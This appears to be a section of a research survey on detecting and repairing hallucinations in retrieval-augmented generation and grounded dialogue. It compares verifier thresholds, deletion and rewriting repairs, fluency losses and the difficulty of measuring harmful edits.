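*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) contains the closest published match to a threshold sweep for grounded dialogue, although the dataset it uses, RAGTruth, has no conversations. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 responses. The system split the flagged responses into claims, and a language model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The system sent claims with probabilities below a threshold to be repaired.

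They compared the flags at thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 with the spans that human annotators had marked. The last column, calculated from their counts, covers only the claims that each threshold adds to those in the row above.

| Threshold | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged | Precision (%) | Precision of the added claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 46 | – |
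| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 33 | 9 |

The verifier ranks claims well, but most of the unsupported claims it can find score below 0.10. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50, the value the system used, flags 83 more unsupported claims but also 451 more supported ones.

This sweep measures detection rather than repair, but the results of repair by deletion follow directly from it. Deletion removes every flagged claim, whether supported or not, so $s=d=1$ and the break-even point is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$ that is 50%, which no threshold in the sweep reaches, so deletion would always remove more supported claims than unsupported ones. Losing a true detail usually matters less than leaving a false one, so a $\lambda$ below 1 is reasonable. Even at $\lambda=0.25$, where the break-even point is 20%, the additional claims flagged by raising the threshold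 to 0.50 wouldn't be worth deleting.

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion with two gentler repairs. The first replaces the claim with a sentence from the source. The second has a language model rewrite the claim. If the rewrite fails a check, the system tries substitution and then deletion. One summary stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source didn't give the arrest date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the rewrite kept the supported half.

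Across all 916 responses, deletion kept 64.3% of the text and the rewriting method kept 80.1%. According to a Llama judge, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 91.4% to 65.3% with deletion and to 70.5% with rewriting. Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 responses, but the system edited 83.5% of those. People didn't rate the edited versions, so it is unknown how many of these edits were harmful.

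*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* includes human judgments of harm in answers to cardiology questions. Of the 606 claims that its verifier initially rejected, people judged 284 to be real hallucinations and 235 to be mistakes by the verifier. The rest conflicted with the guidelines only because they followed another source or edition. Repair was worthwhile overall because it reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but the correction step had introduced 35% of the errors that remained.

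### Losses that a faithfulness score misses

So far, a flip has meant a change in faithfulness, but a response can stay faithful and still get worse. Replies in grounded dialogue should also be fluent, engaging and diverse, and models sometimes copy the source word for word (*Leftover Lunch*, 2023).

REM's published rewrites include several losses of this kind:

- Copying: a draft about tattoo artists became a near-verbatim copy of the source's definition of a tattoo.
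- Changed opinions: in a conversation about barbecue, the draft said "I'll have to try it sometime!" and the rewrite said "I don't know if I'd ever try it."
- Padding: a draft that only asked whether the user had seen *Maleficent* became a longer reply that keeps the question but adds the film's genre, year and cast.

The first and third would score well on faithfulness, because copied text and lists of names are easy to verify. The question about *Maleficent* needed no repair.

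Fluency tends to fall as well. In the human study of Neural Path Hunter, it dropped by 3 to 5.5 points for all three dialogue systems, and Fine-Refine made replies less natural. Variety also fell after REM's repairs at $\tau=0.5$. Jang and colleagues don't report variety at $\tau=1$, where the loss could well be larger because every reply would have REM's style.

A developer can count such losses by defining a good response as faithful, fluent and relevant. This raises $d$, since more rewrites of good drafts count as damage. If $d$ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the worked example, the low threshold still gains 48 responses, but the high threshold goes from a gain of 26 to a loss of 6. The broader definition might also lower $s$, because some corrected replies would no longer count as good. Both changes favor a lower threshold.

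### Measuring harm

A scorer that selects the responses for repair can't also be used to count harmful flips. It rates every response below $\tau$ as bad, so none of the selected responses can count as a good one made worse. In the worked example, the low threshold selects 160 responses, 40 of them faithful. If all the rewrites pass the scorer, its results will show 160 helpful flips and no harmful ones, when there are actually 60 helpful flips and 8 harmful ones.

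A different model from the same family may share some of this bias. The verifier in the RAGTruth experiment was a Qwen model. Deletion lowered the judged hallucination rate by 39 points with a Qwen judge, 26 with Llama and 4 with Gemma. Qwen's figure could be larger partly because the verifier and the Qwen judge miss the same errors. The judges also differ in strictness, and Gemma flagged hallucinations in nearly every response before and after repair. All three ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

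No published study of grounded dialogue seems to vary the threshold over its full range and have people count the harmful flips at each setting. Jang and colleagues' plot of thresholds uses DAE scores rather than human judgments, and the human studies of REM and Neural Path Hunter cover only replies that a detector had already flagged.

Such a study could test every threshold with one experiment. Researchers could repair a random sample of responses regardless of score, and have people judge each draft and its rewrite without knowing which is which. For any $\tau$, they would then add up the flips in judgment between draft and rewrite among drafts that score below $\tau$, because the system would leave the other drafts unchanged.

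At a base rate of 4%, a sample of 1,000 responses contains about 40 unfaithful ones, so an estimate of $s$ near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 15 points. For the average damage rate $d$, an estimate near 0.2 from the 960 faithful responses would have a margin of about 2.5 points. The damage rate is therefore easier to measure precisely, though studies of dialogue repair rarely report it.
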